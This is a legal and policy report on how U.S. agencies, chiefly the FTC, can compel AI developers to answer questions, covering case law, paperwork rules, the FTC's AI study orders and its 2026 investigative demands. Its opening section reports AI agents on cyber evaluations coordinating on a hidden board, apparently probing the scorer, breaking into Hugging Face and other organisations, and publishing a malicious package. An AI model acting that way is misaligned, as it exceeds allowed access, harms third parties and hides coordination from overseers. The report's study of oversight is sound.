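# Information-only requests to frontier AI developers: what regulators can compel, and on what authority

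## What an information-only request is

An information-only request is a public authority's demand that a company answer questions or hand over documents, without any order to change what it does. Regulators have sent such requests to industries from salt to nuclear power, and they now send them to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general AI models. Statutes that apply specifically to these companies identify them by the computing power they use in training, their revenue or their spending.

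A request for information is compulsory if a court can order the company to comply or the company can be fined for not complying. An official's request is voluntary if no law backs it, and the company may decline. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) mentions a similar case, in which the British government asked several leading AI companies for details of their safety practices and published those details.

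Under a standing reporting duty, a legislature or agency sets out in advance which facts or events a whole class of companies must report, whether or not any official asks. A request starts with an official who chooses the question, the addressee and the date. The two can overlap, because an agency may order named companies to keep reporting whenever a defined event occurs. Such an order begins as a request and then operates much like a reporting law.

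An information-only request leaves a company formally free to carry on as before, unlike an order to stop a training run, withdraw a product or add a safeguard. But a developer that must describe its safety tests to a regulator has a reason to run better ones. Kolt and colleagues count this among the benefits of reporting, and think reporting could deter developers from speeding up at the expense of safety. A company may object to a request because of this influence on its conduct.

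### Why regulators want the information

Two incidents in the summer of 2026 illustrate what a regulator might need to ask. Between 11 and 13 July an attacker broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. The company disclosed the attack on 16 July. On 20 July OpenAI found that the attacker was probably a swarm of its own AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on a computer by themselves), according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). The agents were taking a cyber evaluation, a test of their skill at breaking into computer systems.

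METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, published its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* in August 2026. It found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mostly trying to work out how the evaluation's scorer operated, rather than to steal the answer keys.

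On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that three of its models (Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model) had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, the earliest in April. Mythos 5 had also published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for Python software, and the package ran on 15 systems. Anadolu Agency (July 2026) reported the disclosure in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*.

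Hugging Face could see that somebody had attacked it, but most of the evidence of who did it and why was in OpenAI's records. In Anthropic's case, the public disclosure came at least three months after the earliest evaluations. A regulator without the power to request information would have depended on what each company decided to publish and when.

Researchers had described this dependence before either incident. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), a white paper whose contributors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, started from three difficulties: dangerous capabilities can appear in a model unexpectedly, developers struggle to prevent misuse once a model is in wide use, and models spread quickly. It proposed registration and reporting requirements to give regulators "visibility" into development, and listed disclosure regimes, monitoring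 and whistleblower protection as ways of getting it. Visibility was one of at least three building blocks it said were needed, alongside a process for setting safety standards and a way to make developers comply with them.

A year later Kolt and colleagues set out what developers might report and to whom. They noted that the AI Incident Database, with more than 2,000 reports of harm, covered only tangible harms from deployed systems and left out near misses, vulnerabilities and anticipated risks. (The 2026 incidents arose in testing, which such a database covers poorly.) Under their scheme, developers would tell governments about current and upcoming training runs, the results of safety evaluations, safety incidents including near misses, evidence of dangerous capabilities, and safeguards. Only governments would receive details of development, because these are commercially sensitive. Information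 about risks and safeguards would also go to independent experts and to other developers that contributed their own information.

The proposal also set conditions for the authorities that receive such material. They need the security to protect it, staff who can understand it, the legal power and resources to act on it, and enough independence to act impartially. Kolt and colleagues called this combination a new "muscle" that governments would have to develop. Agencies that make compulsory requests need it too, because the power to compel an answer doesn't give an agency the expertise to judge whether the answer is any good.

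### Grades of request

The work a company must do to answer a request varies a good deal. The table sorts requests by that work and gives examples of what an authority might ask after an incident like those of 2026.

| What the authority asks for | What the company has to do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Existing documents | Find and copy them | The logs of the test run and the internal incident report |
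| A compilation of existing facts | Gather facts from several records and put them in order | A list of every occasion in the past year when an agent reached a system outside its test environment |
| New analysis | Reason from the facts and commit itself to a view | An explanation of why monitoring missed the breach, with an estimate of the chance of another |
| New tests | Produce facts that nobody yet has | A repeat of the evaluation under tighter controls, with the results |
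| Continuing reports | Watch for a defined event and report it each time | A notice within a fixed number of days of any further breach |

Requests routinely require a company to copy documents and compile facts, and disputes over this work are mostly about volume and confidentiality. New analysis is harder on the company because an explanation can become an admission. Safety regulators also tend to want analysis most, since most officials would learn very little from the raw logs of 1,200 agents.

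New tests come closest to an order to act. The developer has to use staff time and computing power on work it had not planned, and the work may carry risks. Both of the 2026 incidents began in evaluations, so a regulator that compelled a new cyber test would be compelling the kind of activity that went wrong. Continuing reports may take less effort each time, but they have no natural end, and under American law that can change what kind of legal act the request is.

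### The authority to ask

A federal agency in the United States has no general right to demand answers. It needs a statute. Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024), in *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, went through the statutes already on the books to see whether the government could use them to track and license advanced AI. Their short answer for a complete regime was no, since that would almost certainly take new legislation. Tracking looked more feasible than licensing. They thought the consumer-protection powers of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which include a power to study industries, unlikely to support licences but possibly of use for tracking the creation of models. (In the European Union, Article 91 of the AI Act supplies a power to request information from the providers of general-purpose AI models.)

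The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, which governs how U.S. federal agencies work, writes the need for a statute into law. It forbids an agency to require a report or make any other investigative demand "except as authorized by law". In the leading case, the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Morton Salt Co.* (1950), two companies relied on that prohibition.

The FTC had ordered Morton Salt, International Salt, eighteen other producers and a trade association to stop certain practices in the pricing and marketing of salt, and a federal appeals court had upheld the order with modifications. The companies filed the compliance reports that the court required. Nothing more happened until September 1947, a little over four years later, when the FTC, on its own motion, ordered new reports within thirty days. Each producer had to compile a complete statement of its prices and terms of sale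 since January 1944, and attach its existing price lists and the freight-rate books it used to calculate delivered prices.

Morton and International refused. They doubted that the FTC had any power to issue the order, but did not complain that it was too broad. The government sued for an injunction and the statutory penalty of $100 a day from each company, but lost in both lower courts.

The Supreme Court reversed. Justice Robert Jackson wrote that the FTC could demand the information even if it was on a "fishing expedition" and had no evidence of a violation, but at most a suspicion or curiosity. Courts may summon evidence only for a live dispute, but an agency that Congress has charged with enforcing a law is more like a grand jury, which can investigate on mere suspicion or "just because it wants assurance" that nobody is breaking the law. Under Jackson's test, a demand is valid if the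 inquiry is within the agency's authority, the demand is not too indefinite, and the information is reasonably relevant.

That test does not require probable cause, the showing that police need for a search warrant. Jackson drew on *Oklahoma Press Publishing Co. v. Walling* (1946), in which the U.S. Supreme Court let a labour-standards official enforce a subpoena against a newspaper publisher without a separate showing of probable cause. That official had claimed reason to believe the publisher was violating the statute. *Morton Salt* went further, because the FTC made no such claim. An agency with a suitable statute therefore need not show that an AI developer has done anything wrong before it requests information.

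The fact that nobody has used the power this way before is not a defence either. The salt companies called the FTC's order unprecedented, and the Court answered that an agency does not lose a power by leaving it unused. It added that long disuse may justify looking closely at whether the power exists at all.

The agency's power has limits, but they are loosely defined. An inquiry can exceed that power if it is too sweeping and too remote from the matter under investigation. There is also a limit to what counts as a report. One of the companies had warned that if the FTC won, it could require car makers to file automobiles with their reports, and Jackson replied that the power stopped considerably short of that. A developer told to "report" by handing over a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, could readily cite that remark. A developer told to run costly new tests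 might cite it too, but the analogy is weaker because the agency would still receive a written result.

A company that thinks a demand is excessive must first ask the agency to narrow it. Morton and International had not done so, so the Court declined to consider whether the order was too burdensome. The Court also left open what a court could do if an agency let daily penalties accumulate while avoiding a lawsuit that would test the order, and that uncertainty is part of the pressure on a recipient to answer.

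### When a request becomes a rule

Even an agency with authority to demand information may have to publish the demand in draft and take public comment first if the demand amounts to a rule. The Administrative Procedure Act (as reproduced online by LSU) defines a rule as an agency statement "of general or particular applicability and future effect" meant to implement, interpret or prescribe law or policy, or one that describes the agency's organisation, procedure or practice requirements.

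The words "or particular" mean that a statement addressed to a single company can be a rule, so the number of addressees does not decide whether a request is one. It matters more whether the request has future effect and whether the agency is setting policy. A question about what happened on certain days in July concerns the past and requires only an answer. An order to report every further breach within a fixed time governs the company from then on, and if the agency sends it to every developer, it is hard to tell from a regulation. Requests for new analysis or new tests fall in between. The agency asks once, but a detailed specification of how a developer must test its models could in effect become the standard for testing them.

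When the duty applies, the agency must publish a notice in the Federal Register, the government's daily gazette, giving the legal authority for the rule and its terms or substance, under the U.S. Code's *§ 553. Rule making*. According to PolicyRisk's *Title 5, Government Organization and Employees*, the agency must then accept written comments, add a short statement of its reasons, and generally publish the rule at least 30 days before it takes effect.

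An agency can avoid this in several ways. Matters that involve a military or foreign affairs function are exempt, which could be important if an agency frames AI reporting as national security. Interpretive rules, statements of policy and rules about an agency's own procedure need no advance notice, and an agency may skip notice for good cause if it explains why. It also need not publish notice in the Federal Register if it names the persons subject to the rule and serves them personally, which would be easy with so few frontier developers. It is less clear whether the agency could then also skip their comments, since the exception, as written, is to publication.

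### The Paperwork Reduction Act

Even a request that is not a rule may need approval from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office. Congress passed the Paperwork Reduction Act in 1980, and reauthorised it in 1995, because it was concerned about how much of the public's time federal forms took up. The Congressional Research Service explains in *The Paperwork Reduction Act and Federal Collections of Information* (2024) that an agency needs OMB approval before it puts identical questions to ten or more persons, including companies, outside the federal government. The Act applies to independent commissions such as the FTC and to the Executive Office of the President, and it covers voluntary as well as compulsory questions.

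An agency can reach the threshold of ten even in an industry with only a handful of leading firms. *Controlling Paperwork Burdens on the Public* (1995), in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires the agency to count everyone it addresses within any 12-month period, plus separately incorporated subsidiaries and affiliates if it can reasonably expect the first recipient to pass the questions on to them. If the agency writes to all or most of an industry, the regulations presume that it has reached ten, however few companies the industry has. That presumption would apply to an agency that wrote to six frontier developers because there were only six, though the agency might argue that the actual count rebuts it. An agency that puts a reporting requirement into a rule of general applicability cannot make that argument, because the regulations deem every such requirement to involve ten or more.

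The regulations define "information" broadly as any statement or estimate of fact or opinion, so a request for new analysis needs clearance as much as a request for figures. The term generally excludes questions to a single person and facts that an agency's own staff gather by direct observation. The observation exclusion can apply when government testers examine a model themselves, but not when an agency tells ten developers to run the test and report the results. The Act also covers requirements to disclose information to third parties, including by publishing it. The Supreme Court had held otherwise in *Dole v. United Steelworkers of America* (1990), but Congress overturned that outcome in 1995, according to *Paperwork Reduction Act*, a reference chapter on the statute.

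Clearance is slow. According to the Congressional Research Service, the agency reviews its own proposal, publishes it for 60 days of comment, then submits it to OMB and opens a second, 30-day comment period. OMB has 60 days to decide. The comment periods alone take three months, about the time between Anthropic's earliest misconfigured evaluations and its disclosure. An agency can ask for emergency approval without the comment periods. If OMB approves the request, it assigns a control number that the agency must display on it, and the approval lasts at most three years. If OMB refuses, most agencies must drop the request, but a multi-member independent commission can override the refusal by majority vote.

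An agency that skips the process can lose its ability to compel answers. The Act bars any penalty for ignoring a request it covers if the request lacks a valid control number, or if the agency failed to tell recipients that they need not answer without one. This protection changes little for voluntary requests, which recipients could decline anyway, but it can remove the fine that makes a request compulsory.

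The Act's largest exemption is for investigations. An agency needs no clearance for questions it asks during an investigation or audit of specific companies, whether or not it has brought charges. Under *§ 1320.4 Coverage* in the Code of Federal Regulations, this exemption applies only after the agency has opened a case file, or something equivalent, on the particular party. The Act still covers general investigations of a category of companies, such as an entire industry, except for certain antitrust demands. After an incident like the one at Hugging Face, an agency with a suitable statute could therefore open a file on OpenAI and send detailed questions immediately. To ask every other developer whether the same thing had happened there, it would probably need OMB clearance. Opening a file on each company might not help, because the exemption doesn't cover questions written with the whole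 industry in mind.

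## The FTC's study orders to AI companies

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has twice required AI companies to answer questions without opening a case against any of them. In January 2024 it questioned five companies about cloud-computing firms' investments in AI developers, and in September 2025 it questioned seven about companion chatbots. Only the second study dealt with safety, but both used the FTC's power under section 6(b) of the Federal Trade Commission Act. Hundreds of manufacturers challenged a much broader use of that power in the 1970s and lost.

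### How a study order works

Under section 6(b) the FTC may order companies to file "annual or special" reports or to answer specific questions in writing, and it can require the answers under oath. The questions may concern a company's organisation, business, conduct, practices and management, and its relations with other companies and individuals. As set out in *Appeal of FTC Line of Business Report Litigation*, a 1978 ruling of the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., the section covers any company whose business affects commerce, except banks and common carriers (businesses such as railways that must serve the general public).

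The commissioners first vote on a resolution that defines the subject and authorises compulsory process, meaning demands that a court will enforce. They voted 3–0 for the chatbot study, according to *FTC Demands Answers from AI ‘Companion’ Makers on Kids’ Safety*, an article by the security-software company Bitdefender. The FTC's *Resolution Directing Use of Compulsory Process to Collect Information from Companies* defined the subject as the companies' advertising, safety and data handling practices.

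Each company then receives an order with the resolution enclosed. In the 2025 covering letter, Tabor (2025), the Commission's secretary, asked for a telephone call within about two weeks to discuss timing and format. The FTC's *Order to File a Special Report* (2025) allowed 45 days from service for the full answer, as did the FTC's *Order to File a Special Report* (2024) in the earlier study. Within the first 14 days, each chatbot company also had to tell staff which questions it could not answer from its own records and who held the missing information.

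Companies do much of their bargaining with the FTC in these early weeks. In the 2025 order, the FTC encouraged recipients to propose narrower searches that would still meet its needs. A company that remains dissatisfied can petition the Commission to limit or quash the order, according to a client note from the law firm DLA Piper (2025). If a company fails to comply, the FTC can ask a federal court for mandamus, a court order to perform a legal duty. The court may decide the matter by a summary procedure, without the stages of an ordinary lawsuit.

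In its 2025 order, the FTC warned of penalties for failing to file or for filing a false report, but did not give a daily amount. When Morton Salt refused to report in the 1940s, the penalty was $100 a day. A penalty of that size would matter little to Alphabet or Meta. They have more reason to fear a court order to comply, because defying one risks a finding of contempt.

Under sections 6(f) and 21(d) of the Act, the FTC can publish parts of what it collects when that serves the public interest, but it must protect trade secrets and confidential commercial or financial information. It does this by aggregating or anonymising the information. A company that marks its answers confidential normally gets ten days' notice before the FTC discloses them, so it can object. A company may withhold legally privileged documents if it lists them in enough detail for FTC staff to judge the claim of privilege.

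### The 2024 study of AI partnerships

In January 2024 the FTC voted 3–0 to send orders to Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. By the time of the staff report, public sources put Microsoft's investment in OpenAI at $13.75 billion, Amazon's in Anthropic at $8 billion and Google's in Anthropic at $2.55 billion. The terms of these deals were mostly secret.

The FTC asked for the agreements, the strategic reasons for them, and their practical effects, including decisions about new product releases and rights of oversight. It also asked about competition in AI and for inputs such as computing power. Each company also had to hand over whatever it had told any other government body, including foreign ones, in an inquiry into the same topics. British, French and EU competition authorities were looking at some of the same partnerships. A regulator with a safety question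 could copy this last request to collect what a developer had already told authorities abroad.

The companies had 45 days to respond but kept supplying information until September 2024, about eight months after the orders. The staff report followed in January 2025. Staff had limited themselves to five narrow subjects to work faster.

According to the FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), the cloud companies obtained substantial equity, a share of revenue and, to varying degrees, rights of consultation and control. The developers had to spend a large part of the investment they received on their partner's cloud services. The cloud companies also gained access to information that others might lack, about models, development methods, jointly designed chips and customers' usage. FTC staff suggested that the deals could affect other firms' access to computing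 power and engineers, and make it harder for developers to switch cloud providers.

The study gives an idea of what a 6(b) order can extract from a frontier developer, though it was not about safety. All five companies supplied information, some of it from confidential documents about who could influence a developer's decisions. An agency studying safety would also want to know who has that influence, for instance whether an investor can press for an early release.

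The study also set off a dispute about what conclusions such a small sample can support. The commissioners voted 5–0 to release the report, but two of them dissented from its section on possible effects. Ferguson (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, thought the company documents had added valuable detail, but argued that a quick study of three partnerships could not support broad conclusions about the industry. He advised readers to skip the section or read it very sceptically. Holyoak (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, shared his concerns. The staff had written that the report was not a formal legal or economic analysis. A safety study of a few developers could likewise establish what those companies do, but would be weak evidence about others.

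### The 2025 study of companion chatbots

In September 2025, with Ferguson now chairman, the FTC ordered seven companies to provide information about chatbots that offer users company, emotional support or advice. The FTC said it wanted to know how the companies evaluated the chatbots' safety, restricted children's and teenagers' use of them, limited the effects on these young users, and warned users and parents of the risks. *FTC Opens Inquiry Into AI Chatbots and Their Impact on Children* (Lennett, 2025) lists the recipients as Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta Platforms, OpenAI, Snap and X.AI.

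The order contained 23 numbered specifications, most of them covering the period since January 2022. Several concerned revenue, advertising and personal data. On safety testing and monitoring, each company had to describe in detail, with supporting documents:

- how it trained, tested, audited and red-teamed its products before release (red-teaming means deliberately trying to provoke harmful behaviour), and the same for any underlying model it had built itself, along with the data it had used;
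- its standards for deployment, and every assessment of harmful effects before the first release and before each materially different update, with the metrics and thresholds it applied;
- the job titles and expertise of the people who carried out those assessments, and of whoever approved the release;
- every safeguard it had considered or tested, before or after release, whether it had adopted it, and why it had rejected or removed any;
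- how it looked for harm after release, whether by automated classifiers, human reviewers or users' complaints;
- each output that it had itself linked to a harmful effect or a common complaint, with the date, the user's age group and what the company did about it;
- all research it knew of on links between the product and harm.

The FTC also demanded every document about concerns that employees, agents or contractors had raised over harmful effects. This may be the most useful item for a safety regulator, because companies' published safety reports seldom include warnings from staff.

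The FTC's questions required companies to provide existing documents, compile facts and write a good deal of new analysis, such as their reasons for rejecting a safeguard, but not to run new tests. A company that could not answer fully had to give what it had and explain the gap. The period covered ended when the company had fully complied, so the duty did not continue indefinitely.

The same questions would need little rewording to suit frontier models. The FTC defined "negative impact" as any actual or potential adverse effect connected with a product's outputs, use, design or software architecture, and its definition of "outputs" included actions as well as words. But the definitions limit the inquiry to companion products and users in the United States. The inquiry would not cover AI agents that break into another company's systems during an internal test, so the FTC would need a new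 resolution and a new order to ask about such an incident.

The FTC's two studies had five and seven recipients, fewer than the ten that trigger the Paperwork Reduction Act, so the agency could act without months of clearance. The chatbot study's resolution and covering letter bear the same date. The order told recipients not to seek information from separately incorporated subsidiaries or affiliates, though they had to hand over anything from them that they already held. This instruction probably relates to the count, since passing the questions on could have added those subsidiaries to the total. A request to most of an industry is also presumed to reach ten. That presumption could still have applied, but the five recipients in the first study were parties to three deals and hardly made up an industry. The chatbot study is a closer call, but the FTC's definition of a companion product is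 loose enough to include many general chatbots from other firms, so its seven recipients may not be most of the industry.

The FTC does not appear to have published any findings by August 2026, nearly a year after the orders. In January 2025 the FTC released "research summaries" less than six months into a study of personalised pricing, and Ferguson (2025), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, objected to releasing information piecemeal instead of studying it carefully. The delay in the AI study is consistent with that view. The FTC's questions are public, but parents and other regulators have learned nothing from the AI study about which safeguards the seven companies rejected.

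### The Line of Business litigation

In August 1975 the FTC ordered about 450 of the largest American manufacturers to report their revenues, costs, profits and assets for 1974, broken down by line of business using 260 standard market categories it had drawn up. A companion survey, the Corporate Patterns Report, required more than 1,100 companies to give the value of their shipments in 1972. The FTC planned to add up the figures for each market, see where profits were unusually high or low, and aim later investigations there. 180 companies asked the FTC to quash the line-of-business orders, and 390 asked it to quash the Corporate Patterns orders. The FTC dropped one burdensome question but otherwise refused, and sued the companies that held out.

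By the time they reached the D.C. Circuit, the companies no longer disputed that the FTC had power to conduct such surveys. They objected instead to the procedure, arguing that an order to hundreds of companies was in substance a regulation, and that the FTC should have made it through the notice-and-comment process of the Administrative Procedure Act. They pointed out that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Federal Power Commission had both used rule-making to set up reporting programmes.

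They also relied on the Act's definition of a rule. They argued that collecting the data already prescribed policy, because the FTC would use it to regulate. They also argued that the orders in effect prescribed future accounting practices, because many companies did not keep their books by the FTC's categories and would have to reorganise their accounts to be ready for the next survey.

The court rejected all these arguments. It read the Administrative Procedure Act as dividing an agency's work into rule-making, adjudication (deciding individual cases) and investigation. The Act's provision on investigations expressly mentions requiring a report, and the only condition it sets is that the requirement be authorised by law. Congressman Walter, one of the Act's principal sponsors, had told the House that orders for records or reports were investigative. Section 6(b) provided the necessary authority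 and imposed no procedure of its own. The comparisons with other agencies failed because the SEC's statutes expressly required it to act by rule, and the Federal Power Commission had merely chosen to do so.

The court thought the first argument, about the definition of a rule, went too far. If an agency's plan to use information in regulation made the request a rule, every subpoena would need notice and comment. The court also noted that the orders sought figures for past years and accepted estimates where records were missing. The form told companies that they need not develop new accounting systems, so any company that reorganised its books did so voluntarily, to save itself trouble later.

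That last answer is the least convincing. The judges added that the FTC had made no final decision to repeat the survey every year in the same form, although it had the authority to. But the FTC had passed a resolution in August 1974 requiring annual reports, according to *Aluminum Company of America v. FTC* (S.D.N.Y. 1975), a ruling of the federal trial court in Manhattan. By 1978 it had sent orders for the next survey to 481 companies. A year later GAO, the audit office of Congress, cleared the form for the fourth time and said that four rounds of data would soon be enough to start weighing the programme's benefits against its costs. In practice, the survey was annual for companies deciding how to keep their books. This point probably did not affect the outcome, since the judges' main ground was that a report order is an investigative act.

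The FTC had also consulted far more widely than it had to. It published the Line of Business form in draft, received nearly 100 comments and heard twenty witnesses before revising it. When the companies complained of decisions "behind closed doors", the court could point to that record. An agency that had not consulted anyone would have the same legal argument but would appear less sympathetic.

### A yearly safety report from every frontier developer

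Suppose the FTC ordered every frontier developer to report each year on the safety tests it ran, the incidents it detected and the safeguards it rejected. Section 6(b) authorizes annual reports and orders to a whole class of companies. The reasoning of the 1978 decision would comfortably cover such an order as long as it asked about the past year and let developers answer from their existing records. The FTC could probably also require developers to sort their results into common categories, as it required manufacturers to use its 260 market codes.

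The argument is harder to make if the FTC specifies tests that developers must run in the coming year, or logs they must keep. The court's reply about accounting depended on the companies' freedom to fill in the form with what they already had. A developer that must run a prescribed evaluation to answer the order doesn't have that freedom, and the order starts to look like a rule about how to test models. A duty to report each new incident within days is also uncertain, because the manufacturers reported on years that had already ended and the court did not have to consider an order triggered by a future event.

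An order's purpose could also cause trouble for the FTC. The judges measured relevance against an agency's general purpose, and accepted that the FTC may investigate in order to recommend changes in the law to Congress. That standard is generous but has limits. In a later case, *Federal Trade Commission v. W Turner*, another appeals court refused to enforce an FTC subpoena meant to find out whether a man had enough money to be worth suing for damages. Questions about companion chatbots and children fit easily within consumer protection, but questions about whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon fit less easily. To justify asking them, the FTC might rely on developers' public claims about their safeguards, since false claims of that kind could be deceptive.

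Even if the order is not a rule, it would probably need clearance under the Paperwork Reduction Act because it would go to a whole industry. The Line of Business form went through clearance under an older statute, the Federal Reports Act, which also covered requests to ten or more recipients. Clearance includes public comment, so the public could comment on a proposed yearly safety report even without a rulemaking. The FTC could avoid clearance by choosing nine or fewer developers, provided they did not make up most of the industry, but the resulting report would be incomplete.

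The ruling is less useful to other agencies than to the FTC because it rests on the wording of section 6(b). As the SEC example shows, a differently worded statute can require rule-making for the same kind of report.

### Burden, secrecy and later prosecution

Companies that receive these orders complain first about the work, and the 2025 order demanded a lot of it. Recipients had to break down monthly revenue by age group and hand over every complaint on a long list of subjects, with identities removed. Courts nonetheless presume that a lawful and relevant request is reasonable, unless the company shows that answering threatens to disrupt or unduly hinder its normal operations. In the Line of Business case, the trial judge took five affidavits on the cost of each survey, heard the witnesses in person, and found even the highest estimates trivial compared with the companies' operating budgets.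 Alphabet, Meta and OpenAI would struggle to show that the 2025 order was too burdensome, though a start-up that had to answer the same 23 specifications might have a case.

Litigation can still delay a response until the information is no longer useful. The manufacturers received their Line of Business orders in August 1975, and in 1978 the D.C. Circuit gave them another 30 days to comply. Profit figures from 1974 still had some value for economists, but safety information about an AI model would be of little practical use after three years, because the developer would probably have replaced the model several times.

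The manufacturers also feared that rivals could work back from published market totals to a single firm's figures, exposing its trade secrets. The court told them to raise this with the FTC first, and held that in any case a fear of publication does not excuse a company from answering. Aggregation protected one manufacturer among 450 reasonably well, but it offers much less protection when five companies answer questions about three named deals, because rivals can guess whose contract a finding describes. Safety information may be dangerous to publish even without the company's name if it describes how someone got round a safeguard. The FTC's assurances to recipients are about commercial secrets, so the agency would have to use its discretion to leave such material out.

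The FTC's promises of confidentiality also have exceptions. In *Federal Trade Commission v. Owens-Corning Fiberglas Corporation*, a dispute over subpoenas, the FTC had reserved the right to give documents to Congress and the courts, with ten days' notice "where possible". In January 2026 a lawyer at the firm that had sued Character Technologies and Google over a 14-year-old's suicide also sought FTC records. He filed a freedom-of-information request for the agency's internal assessments of chatbot harm and its communications with AI companies, according to Law Street Media's *A New Wave of Litigation Over AI Chatbots*.

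The strongest objection is that a study may turn into a prosecution. DLA Piper assured its clients that the FTC does not use answers to 6(b) orders for law enforcement, though it added that studies can influence which cases the agency brings later. But in the 1978 case, nine of the manufacturers were also defending themselves in separate FTC proceedings, and they feared that the agency's prosecutors would read their survey answers without going through the normal exchange of evidence. The FTC had just interpreted its rules to let prosecutors see material it had properly obtained by other means. The court enforced the orders against all nine because their complaint concerned the use of the information, not the FTC's right to collect it, and they could raise that complaint in their own cases.

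The manufacturers had one protection, a regulation that restricted the Line of Business data to statistical reports. The chatbot order limits what the FTC may publish, but contains no similar restriction on using the answers for enforcement. In it, the FTC also asks recipients to identify any answers they have already given to a civil investigative demand, the tool it uses when it suspects a violation. A careful company will give more guarded explanations in response to a study order because an enforcement lawyer might read them.

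There is little sign so far that the 2024 answers have led to a case. On 30 September 2026, the FTC confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over risks to consumers, not over the cloud partnerships (Keith, 2026, *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*).

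## The FTC's investigative demands to OpenAI and Anthropic

On 14 October 2026 the FTC sent civil investigative demands, which the press usually calls civil subpoenas, to Anthropic and OpenAI. Unlike the recipients of a study order, the two companies are under investigation for possible violations of the law, and the FTC may sue them.

### What the FTC has confirmed

The FTC normally keeps its investigations private, but it has confirmed the outline of this one. According to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, a spokesperson said after the demands went out that the FTC wanted information about potential consumer-protection violations, and declined further comment. Curi (2026), in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, cites a spokesperson as saying that the FTC sent Anthropic executives demands for testimony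 on 26 October. The spokesperson said individuals at other AI companies had also received such demands, but gave no details.

One unnamed person is the only public source for the contents of the October document demands. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) cites that person as saying that each demand was more than 50 pages long and covered security incidents, safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies. The person also said that the FTC planned to make top executives testify about their products and would later send demands to third-party AI organisations.

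One of those organisations may be METR, the evaluator that investigated the attack on Hugging Face. On 30 September a senior FTC official, also unnamed, told Reuters that the agency planned to compel testimony from executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and METR, according to CNA's *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI*. The FTC has not confirmed that METR has received anything. (CBS News suggested that the companies might have to testify before Congress, but under a civil investigative demand witnesses testify to FTC investigators.)

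It is also unclear when the investigation began. The FTC says it began in the summer. According to Walker (2026), in *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*, the New York Post reported that it was already under way when OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack in July. The official who spoke to Reuters said only that FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson had concerns about the companies before the attack and that the attack made the matter more urgent.

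By 4 November the FTC had not announced any action against either company, named the Anthropic executives who would testify or said when they would do so, according to Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026). OpenAI had said it would cooperate constructively. Some states have moved faster. Eight sued OpenAI on the day the FTC sent its demands, alleging that ChatGPT harms minors. California has since sued the company over reports that its models carried out cyberattacks by themselves, and Arizona has opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI and other companies over suspected intrusions into banks by AI agents, according to 24 Chasa's *Аризона разследва OpenAI заради опасения от атаки на техни ботове срещу банки*.

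### How a civil investigative demand works

Section 20 of the FTC Act, which Congress added in 1980, lets the FTC demand documents, physical objects, written answers and oral testimony before it brings a case. The FTC needs reason to believe that the recipient may have information relevant to a possible violation, but not that the recipient committed one. It can therefore question an outside evaluator such as METR about OpenAI, which might make developers more careful about what they show evaluators.

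The commissioners must first pass a resolution authorising the investigation, and one of them must sign each demand. The resolution can be very broad. In November 2023 the FTC voted 3–0 for a resolution that authorises civil investigative demands for ten years in investigations of products and services that use AI or are claimed to. The October demands may rest on that resolution, in which case the commissioners did not need to vote again.

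Each demand must state the nature of the conduct under investigation and the law it may violate, which a study order need not do. Courts do not require much detail in that statement. In *FTC v. Invention Submission Corp.* (1992), the D.C. Circuit held that the FTC need not settle on a narrow theory of its case before filing a complaint. The FTC's first demand to OpenAI, which the Washington Post published in July 2023, gave only a general description. In 20 pages of questions, the FTC said it was investigating unfair or deceptive practices in privacy and data security, and risks of harm to consumers, including harm to their reputations.

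A company that objects must first discuss its objections with FTC staff. It can then petition the commissioners to limit or quash the demand, but must do so within 20 days of service or by the deadline for answering, whichever comes first. For a demand served on 14 October, the last day would have been 3 November, unless the FTC extended the time. The agency generally publishes these petitions and its rulings on them, which gives a company preparing to go public, as Anthropic is, a reason to negotiate privately instead.

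If the company still refuses, the FTC must ask a federal district court to order it to comply. The court applies the lenient *Morton Salt* test. The company risks being held in contempt only if it disobeys the court's order.

| | Study order (section 6(b)) | Civil investigative demand (section 20) |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | To learn how companies or an industry behave | To find out whether someone has broken the law |
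| What the FTC needs | A subject within its authority | Reason to believe the recipient may have information about a possible violation |
| What the FTC must tell the recipient | The questions | The questions, the conduct under investigation and the law that may apply |
| Oral testimony | No | Yes |
| If the company refuses | A court order, and possible daily penalties for failing to report | A court order |
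| Usual outcome | A public report | Closure, a settlement or a lawsuit |

The two tools differ more in purpose than in what the FTC must show to use them. The FTC said its 2024 study of AI partnerships was meant to improve its internal understanding of the deals. It describes the current investigation as a search for violations but, as Keith noted, has not said whether it has found any.

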